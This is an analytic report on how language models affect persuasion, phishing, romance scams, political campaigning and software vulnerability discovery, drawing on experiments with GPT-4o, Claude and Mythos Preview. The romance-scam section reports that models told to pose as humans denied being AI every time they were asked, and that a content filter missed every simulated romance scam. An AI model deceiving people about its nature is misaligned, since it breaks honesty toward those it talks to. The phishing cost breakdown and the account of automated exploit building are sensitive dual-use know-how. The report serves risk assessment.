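*Post-training*, the further training that shapes how a finished model behaves, made a bigger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also tried post-training aimed at persuasion. They trained a second model, called a *reward model*, on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each possible reply would shift the other person's opinion. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. For open-weight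 models, this added 2.3 points to a starting effect of 7.3. Training the models to imitate successful conversations added almost nothing. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points from the reward model, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

The result for small models is the most worrying. According to the July 2025 preprint by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, the reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model of this size can run on a laptop, so safeguards on commercial models would not stop someone who used it.

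However, the small model relied on a reward model to choose its replies. This reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on tens of thousands of conversations in which researchers had measured the change in opinion. Few people have such data, and AISI does not allow the researchers to share most transcripts from the 2026 experiments, partly because others could use them to train a persuasive model.

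Changing the instructions took far fewer resources. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that campaigners regard highly did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive, including appeals to the listener's moral values and *deep canvassing*, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing.

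In these experiments, each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. At that rate, the slowed 2026 model should have lost about 7.5 points by making 25 fewer claims, but it lost only 4.2. Claims probably have diminishing returns, which would also explain why the logarithmic scale fits so well.

Personal data made the models only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told some models what the participant thought and why, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and none of the three methods added more than one point.

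An experiment by Salvi and colleagues with GPT-4 seems to contradict this. eWeek's *'Fascinating and Terrifying': AI Wins 64% of Online Arguments Compared to Humans* describes the model's persuasive ability as "supercharged" by personal data. With that data, GPT-4 was more persuasive than its human opponents in 64.4% of the debates that had a clear result, and the odds that someone would change their opinion were 81% higher. But the 81% comes from comparing GPT-4 using personal data with humans debating each other, so it combines the benefit of the data with any advantage GPT-4 already had. The *Science* experiments compared models with and without the data and had far more participants, so their small figure is the better guide to the effect of personal data. It may be small because any conversation is already somewhat personal, since a participant who explains her objection tells the model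 what it most needs to address.

Combining the most effective models, instructions and training produced a shift of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the shift was 26.1 points.

### Whether the claims are true

The 2026 experiments suggest that inaccurate claims persuade people too. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasion between conditions, while the number of all claims accounted for 89%. If false claims persuaded nobody, the count of accurate claims should have predicted persuasion at least as well. The evidence is modest, because there were only 13 conditions and the claims were sorted by an automated fact-checker, whose mistakes alone would make the count of accurate claims a worse predictor.

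The participants' own ratings are consistent with this. People were about equally likely to think their partner had "lied or made things up" whether that partner had made many false claims or few. They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

Lying does not necessarily make a model more persuasive. In one of the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told a large model to use fabricated information. It made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

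Asking a model for more information appears to make its claims less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combination of methods, 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. AISI suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that this may happen because a model eventually runs out of reliable facts and continues with weaker ones. A campaign could therefore spread a good deal of misinformation without instructing the model to produce any.

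### From opinions to actions

Changing people's stated opinions is easier than getting them to act. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

Compared with a neutral chat, the model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, which is the basis for the claim that the model was more than three times as effective. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more certain, with a confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1. More people donated after talking to the model, and those who did gave more.

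Linch objects that the study overstates this result, since fractions of a pound may reveal little about real donations. The criticism is fair, because participants were giving away a small bonus the researchers had just handed them, which is much easier than signing up for a monthly payment.

Other evidence suggests that persuading people to act works differently from changing their opinions, so the donation result may not be further support for the claim-count account. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used models to ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Instructing the model to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change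 opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

Across the 15 conditions of the first petition experiment, the effect on opinions had almost no correlation with the effect on signing. With so few conditions, the true correlation could lie between about −0.5 and +0.5, so this does not show that the two are unrelated. They could plausibly be unrelated, though, because opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters, who need a reason to sign now rather than more facts.

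The researchers therefore told the model in the donation experiment to explain what a gift would achieve in practice. The model succeeded, which shows that its advantage extends to getting people to take a small action, but the number of claims may not have been the cause.

### What remains after several months

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues invited the participants back, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their statements again, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. The table gives the effects for these returning participants, with 95% confidence intervals for the later ratings.

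| Persuader | Straight after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) |

About six-sevenths of the models' effect had disappeared. The human effect was too small to detect, though the interval suggests a little of it may have remained. The models were still 1.5 points ahead of the humans. Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister a plan for this follow-up, so it deserves somewhat less confidence than the main results.

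Earlier studies followed up sooner and found that more of the effect remained. In the *Science* experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Linch also cites an experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later. The models and topics differed each time, so these figures do not show how a single effect changes over time, but it would be a mistake to assume that the effect at one month lasts for a year.

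Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting months is hard to explain as participants telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. This is convincing for the 1.9 points that lasted, but some of the 11 points that vanished may still have come from participants trying to please the researchers.

The effect on donations faded too. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, participants received another £1 and decided again how much to give. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the new decision. But the charity kept the first donation, so an effect that lasts only a few minutes is enough for someone who wants a single payment or signature. Changing public opinion would require the effect to last much longer. Repeated conversations might sustain it, but nobody tested that.

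### How far the results reach

The participants were volunteers who earned about £12 an hour, and many took part several times. Practice doesn't explain the models' lead, because it also held in first sessions. It held in 45 of 49 subgroups too. But people who sign up for paid surveys may be unusually willing to read long messages from a stranger. The conversations about policy lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people would give that much time to an unwanted political message. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes getting their attention as the harder problem.

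All the conversations were in writing. People may be more persuasive when they can use their voice or face, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which video added little to text. The persuaders were also strangers. A friend or family doctor starts with trust that a canvasser lacks, so outperforming canvassers doesn't show that a model could outperform a friend or doctor.

Opinions about a well-known candidate may be harder to move than opinions about policy. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment from the 2024 US presidential election in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

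Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of AI persuasion in the world than to the experiments, and places current systems between the median person and the median professional in persuasive skill. He defines persuasion much more broadly, to include building relationships and shaping what whole communities believe. On that definition his estimate is reasonable, and it is compatible with current systems' clear lead in short written conversations.

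### Which kind of help this is

For an organisation that can already hire canvassers, a persuasive model automates known steps. It works faster than any employee could, and in these experiments it was also more persuasive. The model is closer to skill uplift for someone who argues badly. Letting it hold the conversation for him would add about 8 points to his effect, more than doubling it, without making him a better persuader.

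The evidence for a new capability is weak. At a debater's pace, the model was only as persuasive as a coached debater, so people can make equally persuasive arguments. No person can write 300 relevant words in a second, but a team with a library of prepared answers might come close. The experiments could not test this because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the human conversations. Professionals who could paste in prepared material would probably lose to the model by a smaller margin.

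The experiments also did not measure uplift in the strict sense, because no group of persuaders could consult a model while they talked. A canvasser using a model might do better than either would alone, or she might slow the model down.

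## Persuasion in fraud and political campaigns

Researchers paid the people in those experiments to sit through a conversation. A fraudster or a political campaign has to choose a target, reach that person, hold their attention, get them to act, and profit from the action. A language model makes some of these steps much cheaper but barely affects others.

| Step | What a model changes | What still limits the sender |
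|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Looks up public information about each person | Mistaken identity, people with little about them online |
| Reaching her | Writes a different message for everyone | Spam filters, account checks, the price of advertising |
| Holding her attention | Keeps up many conversations in many languages | Most people ignore strangers |
| Getting her to act | Does about as well as trained people, sometimes better | Reluctance to do anything costly |
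| Profiting | Very little so far | Payment routes and money laundering, or the need for a great many votes |

### Phishing emails

*Phishing* is sending messages that pose as something trustworthy to get people to click a link, give up a password or pay. *Spear phishing* tailors the message to one person. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) built a tool that searched the web for information about a person, then wrote and sent them an email. They randomly divided 101 people, recruited mainly around universities, into four groups.

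| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email (control group) | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| Model alone | 54% |
| Model, with a person correcting its work | 56% |

The participants expected marketing emails and did not know that the researchers were tracking clicks. They had also told the researchers their field and where they studied or worked, which made them easier to look up. The tool found accurate and useful information about 88% of its targets and profiled the wrong person in 4% of cases.

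Each group in this study had only about 25 people, too few to prove that models match human experts, though people often cite it as proof. By a rough calculation, the true difference between the model and the experts could be as large as 28 percentage points in either direction. The tasks also differed, because the experts wrote a single email about research positions and sent it to their whole group, while the model wrote a new email for each person. The tailored emails did no better than the single email, whose offer was well chosen for an audience of students and researchers.

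Models seem to have improved. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, 30–44% of people clicked on emails written by GPT-4, compared with 69–79% for emails written by people following an expert method. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same click rates as the 2024 paper, so those rates are not evidence about 2026 models.

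A much larger study, *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), also suggests that models write phishing emails about as well as communications professionals do. It tested emails on roughly 9,000 employees of a public university. According to *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), a survey of the field, the model's emails were as effective as the professionals'.

### What the saving is worth

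If the model's emails are only as good as an expert's, its advantage is cost. Heiding and colleagues timed themselves doing the tool's work by hand for four targets, and it took about 34 minutes per person. The model did it for about four cents. Their own figures show what this could mean for a fraudster in a low-wage country:

1. **Income per email.** 54% of recipients click, an assumed 2.35% of those lose money, and each loses $136. That makes 0.54 × 0.0235 × $136 ≈ $1.73, whoever wrote the email.
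2. **Cost by hand.** The study allows half an hour of work at $5.47 an hour, plus one cent for sending. The total is about $2.75, so the fraudster loses $1.02 per email.
3. **Cost with the model.** One minute of work costs 9 cents, the model 4 cents and sending 1 cent. The total is 14 cents, so the fraudster gains $1.59.

Using the model instead of an expert turns the fraudster's loss into a profit, even though it fools no additional people. The fraudster would first have to recover the cost of building the tool, which Heiding and colleagues estimate at $16,120. On these figures, that would take about 10,000 targets.

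The researchers measured only one part of the income, the click rate. They took the 2.35% from legitimate online marketing and the $136 from an industry estimate. Their cost for writing by hand is also too high for the emails they tested, because the experts wrote one email for about 25 people. Half an hour of work then costs about 11 cents per recipient, and the expert's profit rises to $1.61 per email, about the same as the model's. The saving is therefore large only when each target needs a separate message. Heiding and colleagues argue that this is the normal case, since one email is unlikely to suit a large and varied audience.

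The largest recent experiment, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), supports them. It tested personalised phishing on about 7,700 people. According to Fame Systems' *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026), they were employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig. The researchers started with only email addresses and used them to search for public information. Phishing Tackle, a security company, reports that the personalised messages had nearly three times the click rate of generic ones and cost about three cents each.

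This is consistent with the finding that personal data adds less than a point to a model's persuasive effect in conversation. People in a conversation tell the model what they care about, but an email has to look relevant before the recipient has replied.

Whether models make phishing more successful or only cheaper therefore depends on what they are compared with. Using a model instead of a skilled writer mostly saves money. But few criminals would pay a skilled writer to research every lecturer and lab technician. Phishing Tackle notes that tailored messages were so expensive that criminals mostly sent them to people such as finance directors and system administrators. Everyone else got generic emails, which get fewer clicks per message than emails written by a model.

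*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) also suggests that personalisation helps, though its evidence comes from readers' ratings of emails. Readers rated model-written emails as more realistic than real phishing samples (4.17 against 3.77) and were less suspicious of the more personalised ones. People may behave differently when hurrying through their own inbox than when judging emails for a study.

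An email also has to get past the spam filter. Heiding and colleagues had to tone down their ordinary phishing email until every email program they tested accepted it. Filters that look for known malicious text will struggle when every message is different, but defenders can use models too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen emails are far too few to show that such a filter is practical, because the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 15%, and no office would tolerate losing that much legitimate email. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the Braunschweig study, advises organisations to assume that personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts and to limit the damage in advance.

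### Romance and investment scams

A romance scam has to hold a victim's attention for weeks, much longer than the few seconds a phishing email needs. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes "romance-baiting", in which a scammer contacts strangers, befriends or courts those who reply, and then draws them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Crime syndicates run these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, often with trafficked workers.

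Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, most of them low-level scammers who had survived trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on finding victims and gaining their trust. This work is mostly scripted text, which a model could plausibly take over. All 34 insiders interviewed after mid-2024 said they used ChatGPT daily, to polish messages, draft replies and translate. Translation is skill uplift for a worker who speaks no Arabic or Portuguese, because it lets him court victims he could not have talked to before.

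To find out whether a model could build trust by itself, the researchers had volunteers chat on WhatsApp with two partners for a week. One was a person and the other was a model posing as a person, which the researchers didn't reveal until the end. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished the study, 46% installed the model's app and 18% installed the human's. These participants also trusted the model more and sent it most of their messages.

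That is ten people against four, but the comparison favoured the model in two ways. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced scammers under threat of punishment. The model also recommended a productivity app while the human partners recommended a puzzle game, and some people may have preferred the productivity app. The experiment is good evidence that a model can keep up a false identity for a week and win real trust, but weak evidence that it would outperform a professional scammer.

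The researchers also asked the volunteers to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, which removed the hardest part of holding someone's attention. Many real targets ignore the first message. A free app is also a much smaller request than a large investment.

Safeguards did little to prevent misuse. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI denied being AI every time the researchers asked, because they had been instructed to pose as a person. Llama Guard 3, a content filter from Meta, flagged 98% of simulated tax scams but did not correctly identify any of 250 simulated romance scams. The romance scam conversations consist of friendly talk, so a filter that checks each message for threats or suspicious requests has nothing to flag.

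Criminals can also buy much of what a scam needs besides conversation. Insiders described social media profiles set up with purchased identity documents for $70 to $100 and copies of fake investment websites for about $200. Those prices might deter a beginner but not a syndicate. The final stage, extracting the money, is harder to automate. Insiders consistently said that senior specialists take over at this point because one mistake can waste weeks of work. They also have to run the fake platform and launder the proceeds.

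### The price of a voter's attention

Political campaigns can easily find people to persuade but struggle to get them to listen. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) measured both how persuasive a chatbot is and how much it costs to get someone to talk to it.

Two experiments with more than 10,000 people compared Claude models with videos of people making a political case. The first experiment used a three-minute appeal by a teacher, and the second used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The models and the videos were about equally persuasive. Five weeks after the first experiment, both still raised support for a policy on student fees by about 5 percentage points.

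The researchers then tried to recruit people from outside the survey. They spent $199.74 on advertising through Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and got 55 conversations in which the user typed at least one message. Each conversation cost $3.68, including about 5 cents for the model. If one conversation in 20 produces a lasting change of opinion, persuading one voter costs about $74 ($3.68 ÷ 0.05). Offering people a dollar to talk lowered that cost to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific lowered it to $48.

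Chen and colleagues estimate that a voter persuaded by ordinary advertising costs $100, which makes the chatbot look cheaper. However, they treated the two methods very differently. They asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would survive in real life. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. They used the 1% for advertisements and did not reduce the chatbot's effect at all:

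- At 1%, an advertisement persuades 1 viewer in 2,000. At 5 cents per view, that costs $100 per persuaded voter.
- At 14%, it persuades 1 viewer in about 140, which costs about $7.
- If the chatbot kept only half of its survey effect, its cost would double to between $96 and $148.

The assumptions favour the chatbot, so they strengthen the researchers' conclusion that chatbots did not pose a much greater threat than existing campaign methods, but they also make the headline comparison almost useless for judging which method is cheaper. The comparison also counts voters as "persuaded" if they changed their minds about a policy, which may not change their votes.

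The 2026 models are probably more persuasive than the ones Chen and colleagues tested. If a new model had twice the lasting effect, the cost would fall from $74 to $37, but the campaign would still have to find people willing to talk. When the researchers offered a dollar, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 of them, fewer than 1%, had a conversation of at least two messages.

Cost estimates that leave out this problem can be far too low. *Tailored Truths* (2025) puts the cost of debating everyone in an American town of under 50,000 people at about $50, assuming that everyone can be approached online. At $3.68 per conversation, 50,000 conversations would cost $184,000.

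Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that a message's total effect is the number of people who see it multiplied by its average effect on each. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as typical ones. For example, a message that persuades 1% of a million readers persuades 10,000 people, while one that persuades 5% of 20,000 readers persuades only 1,000.

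This argument is strongest for a campaign that has to buy its audience. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. A company that runs one of these chatbots could influence its users without paying for advertising, so the cost per persuaded voter is a poor measure of that risk.

### From agreement to action

In the petition experiments, the arguments that changed people's opinions were not the best at getting them to sign. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models changed opinions most when people felt they had learned something, but how much they felt they had learned did not predict how many signed.

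The technique made little difference to signing. Besides giving information, the researchers tried techniques such as emotional appeals, concrete plans for when to act, and a sequence of growing commitments. The most effective technique, which let the model combine all the others, raised signing by 23.7 percentage points, only 7.5 points more than information alone. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to using AI this way may be getting people to start the conversation, rather than finding the right technique.

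The evidence is weaker for actions that demand more effort than signing a petition. Participants could raise money for the organisation behind the petition by clicking a button up to 100 times. Those who had talked to a persuasive model clicked only 2.3 more times on average, and the difference was no longer significant when the researchers excluded one petition about child poverty. They also donated an average of 8 pence more from their bonus.

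The attention problem is less severe here because the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. Campaigns often have the email addresses of past donors and members, who are more likely to reply than strangers. A model may therefore be more useful for getting supporters to act than for winning over opponents.

### Cheap labour and scarce attention

Producing persuasive text has not been a serious obstacle to propaganda for some time. Stafford's *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* describes an experiment with GPT-3, a model from 2020. Reading propaganda doubled the share of people who agreed with its message, and the professionally written originals were only slightly more persuasive than the model's versions. With some human help, the best of the model's articles appeared to be more persuasive than the originals. But the effect of a real influence operation, in which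 a government or other group secretly spreads propaganda, depends on how many people see its posts and take them seriously. The experiment could not measure this, because everyone in it was given an article to read.

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a paper that has not yet been peer-reviewed, argues that fears about AI's effect on public opinion are likely to prove exaggerated, mainly because most people will continue to read little political news however much of it AI produces. This argument is persuasive for mass politics. A campaign needs many people to change their minds or turn out, its opponents can use the same models, and much of the effect of a conversation fades within months.

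The argument is much weaker for fraud. In the phishing example, only about 13 emails in 1,000 led to a payment, but the fraudster still made money because he loses very little when people ignore him. A model can be dangerous here just by making labour cheap, because he can then send tailored messages to people who were not previously worth the effort. In romance scams, people who have answered the first message often keep giving the scammer their attention, and the main expense is the staff who keep the conversation going.

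Language models have not yet taken over the fraud business. A reader commenting on *human study on ai spear phishing campaigns*, a forum post about the 2024 phishing experiment, found this odd if models are so useful to fraudsters, and the reply was that a takeover was "just a matter of time". The insiders who spoke to Gressel and colleagues gave a more specific reason, which was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model to do all the talking. That could change as models get cheaper or as police raids make the scam compounds more expensive to run.

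## Finding and proving security flaws in code

Human labour in computer security costs much more than running a model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from general release, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in widely used software and had written working exploits for some of them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's staff tested the model. Later evidence supports much of what the paper reported, though software makers have so far fixed only a small fraction of the flaws.

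### How a model examines code

The researchers put a program and its source code (the text its programmers wrote) in an isolated environment with no internet connection. They then gave the model a short instruction that amounted to "find a vulnerability". A typical run went like this:

1. The model read the code and formed a hypothesis about where a flaw might be.
2. It ran the program to test the hypothesis.
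3. If the test failed, it revised the hypothesis or added diagnostic code and tried again.
4. It reported either that it had found nothing or that it had found a flaw, with a *proof of concept*, an input or short program that triggers the flaw.

The researchers gave each copy of the model a different file, because a thousand copies with the same instruction would keep finding the same flaw. The model had first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain a vulnerability, and the copies started with the highest-rated files. At the end, another copy read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and important.

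Programmers already had automated tools for finding security flaws. A *fuzzer* feeds a program millions of random inputs and records which ones make it crash. A pattern-based scanner reads the code without running it and looks for patterns known to be risky, such as a database command that includes text typed by a user. A fuzzer may never try the rare combination of inputs that triggers a flaw, and a scanner also flags harmless code that fits the pattern.

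Both tools miss flaws of logic for a more basic reason. They have no information about what a program is supposed to do. A login page that admits anyone who leaves the password blank doesn't crash, and it may contain no line that looks suspicious. It is flawed only because a login page is supposed to keep strangers out. A language model can infer that purpose from the code and its documentation. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found several ways to log in without a password or to gain an administrator's powers.

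Logic flaws are also harder to confirm. In a memory error, the program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it, and a checking tool can detect this as it happens. When Anthropic sent Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, 112 bugs that the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had found, all were real. No such checking tool exists for logic flaws, so a person has to judge whether the program is doing something it shouldn't. This is one reason Anthropic concentrated on memory errors.

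### The problem of remembered answers

The simplest way to test a model is to give it code with a known vulnerability and see whether it can find or exploit the flaw. But the answer is often online, and the model may have seen it in training. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to exploit known flaws in the Linux operating system, the model referred to published guides in a few cases. It had also reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's existing tests, so Carlini and colleagues turned to zero-days, which are previously unknown flaws with no published answer the model could have memorized.

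This solves most of the problem. A zero-day may still resemble a flaw already fixed in another program, in which case the model only has to recognise a familiar mistake. Human experts find many flaws the same way, so the result is still as useful.

Another solution is to test models on flaws that became public after their training data ends. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency) that real attackers had exploited. In a simulation, Mythos Preview broke into all 12 and took $35 million, about 75% more than the next best model.

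### Decades-old flaws

Three of the flaws that Anthropic has made public show the range of what the model found:

| Software | Age of the flaw | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | 27 years | Crash a computer over the network |
| FFmpeg, a library that processes video | 16 years | Crash the program; probably hard to take further |
| FreeBSD, an operating system | 17 years | Take full control of a server over the internet |

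A flaw's age is an imperfect sign of how hard it is to find. FFmpeg is one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world, and every fuzzer and reviewer had missed its flaw. The FreeBSD flaw, however, was fairly simple and may have survived because everyone assumed someone else had checked. A model can search files that nobody would pay an expert to read.

The OpenBSD search took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but that figure is misleading because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The search also produced several dozen other findings, none as serious. If there were about 40, the search cost around $500 per finding. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000.

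### Turning flaws into exploits

Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6 most clearly in building exploits. Opus 4.6 had found several flaws in the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages, and Anthropic asked both models to exploit them. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more. These are totals of attempts, not of separate flaws. The test left out the browser's *sandbox*, a barrier that keeps a malicious page away from the rest of the computer, so none of these exploits would have been enough to take over a computer running ordinary Firefox.

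A broader test covered about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, with one run per entry point. Anthropic graded the worst crash each model could cause on a scale from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6 got past grade 2 only once, reaching grade 3. Mythos Preview reached grade 5 on ten fully up-to-date targets, which is about one entry point in 700, though a single success may be enough for an attacker.

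Good defences still stopped the model in some cases. It could not exploit the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) over a network, even after several thousand scans. But it did build nearly a dozen exploits, each combining two to four flaws, that let someone with an ordinary account take full control. The FreeBSD exploit worked partly because the usual protections did not cover that piece of code.

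Two academic tests gave similar results. In ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, models try to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could run code of its choice in 21 cases, while no other model with the same set-up could do so in any. In ExploitGym, a larger test with the main defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of 898 tasks and Opus 4.6 in 15. Anthropic ran these trials of its own models, though ExploitBench's creators verified the results on their test.

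Both tests use published flaws, so memory could explain some of the successes, but probably not Mythos Preview's exploit for a flaw in V8. That exploit was more reliable than any publicly known one, and it used an approach that one of ExploitBench's creators had privately considered and dismissed as too complex.

Sceptics can fairly object that the model mostly finds familiar types of flaw and exploits them with familiar techniques. Carlini and colleagues agree, but reply that most human attackers do the same. The objection still matters for deciding what kind of help the model gives. For experts it is largely automation, since professional testers told Anthropic that some exploits the model wrote in hours would have taken them weeks. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning. This is closer to skill uplift, although the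 model did the work and the engineers may have learned nothing. The best argument that the model has a new capability is the breadth of its search, because no team of experts could feasibly read every important file in a thousand projects this closely.

### What outsiders have confirmed

Anthropic chose which successes to describe, and in April it withheld the details of more than 99% of its findings because nobody had fixed the flaws yet. It published digital fingerprints of some reports, which can later prove that it had those reports at the time, but not that they describe real flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) criticises the company for asking the public to trust it.

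In the first outside check, contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme that gives selected organisations access to the model, reports less favourable results from a larger check in May. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside firms, assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws, but only 62.4% to be of high or critical severity.

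Anthropic (2026) also publishes running totals for flaws that all its models have found in open-source software:

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but this rate may not hold for the other 31,590. Anthropic gives priority to findings that look serious, and it counts a flaw as confirmed even if someone else had already reported it or the maintainers don't intend to fix it. The number of fixes is better evidence that the flaws matter, but fixes come later. Maintainers, many of them volunteers with little time, have fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

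*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares Anthropic's claims with its public record of individual findings about five months after the programme began. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, counted 202 fixed findings and 245 that Anthropic had withdrawn, so he doubts Anthropic's high confirmation rate. Anthropic may have withdrawn some findings because others had already found the flaws, as maintainers had fixed at least 18 before Anthropic reported them. His severity figures are more damaging, because Claude had rated 91.5% of the findings high or critical where both ratings were available, while the maintainers had given those ratings to only 51.3%.

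### Mozilla's results

Mozilla provides better evidence because its own engineers had to decide whether each flaw was worth fixing. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Mozilla, 2026) reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 bugs found with the model, of which Mozilla rated 180 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. One flaw was 20 years old, and fuzzers had missed another for years.

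Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Of these, 271 came from Mythos Preview, outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla found the other 111 itself. About a third of those 111 also came from Mythos Preview, so the model accounts for roughly 310 bugs, or nearly three-quarters of the total.

*Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's April announcement, which says that Firefox 148 had fixed only 22 bugs found with Opus 4.6. Mozilla credits the improvement to both the models and a much better system for running them, which it built in the meantime, so the counts don't show that Mythos Preview is twelve times as good at finding flaws. Mozilla was already finding many unknown flaws with Opus 4.6 in the new system before it switched to Mythos Preview.

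Mozilla had tried models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they produced too many false alarms to be practical. The new system solved this by having the model write and run a test for each suspected flaw, and discarding any report that it cannot reproduce.

A bug that Mozilla rates as high severity is not necessarily enough for an attack. Mozilla rates bugs by their symptoms, such as memory errors, and generally doesn't build an exploit to check whether an attacker could use them. An attacker would usually have to combine several flaws to get through the browser's layers of defence. Mozilla's records also show that the models tried many times to escape the sandbox in a way that an earlier change to Firefox's design had blocked.

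### The burden on maintainers

Anyone can produce a plausible but false bug report in seconds, and a maintainer may need hours to disprove it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports after a flood of worthless AI-written ones. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) says that these gave way around March 2026 to "high quality chaos", in which the reports are better but maintainers still have to deal with them.

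Even accurate reports can be of little use. In one project, 41 of 45 AI findings in curl were real problems. Stenberg describes them as mostly theoretical, since no user had ever run into them, and says curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial. Mythos Preview was less accurate. According to Garrity, three of its five findings in curl were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability.

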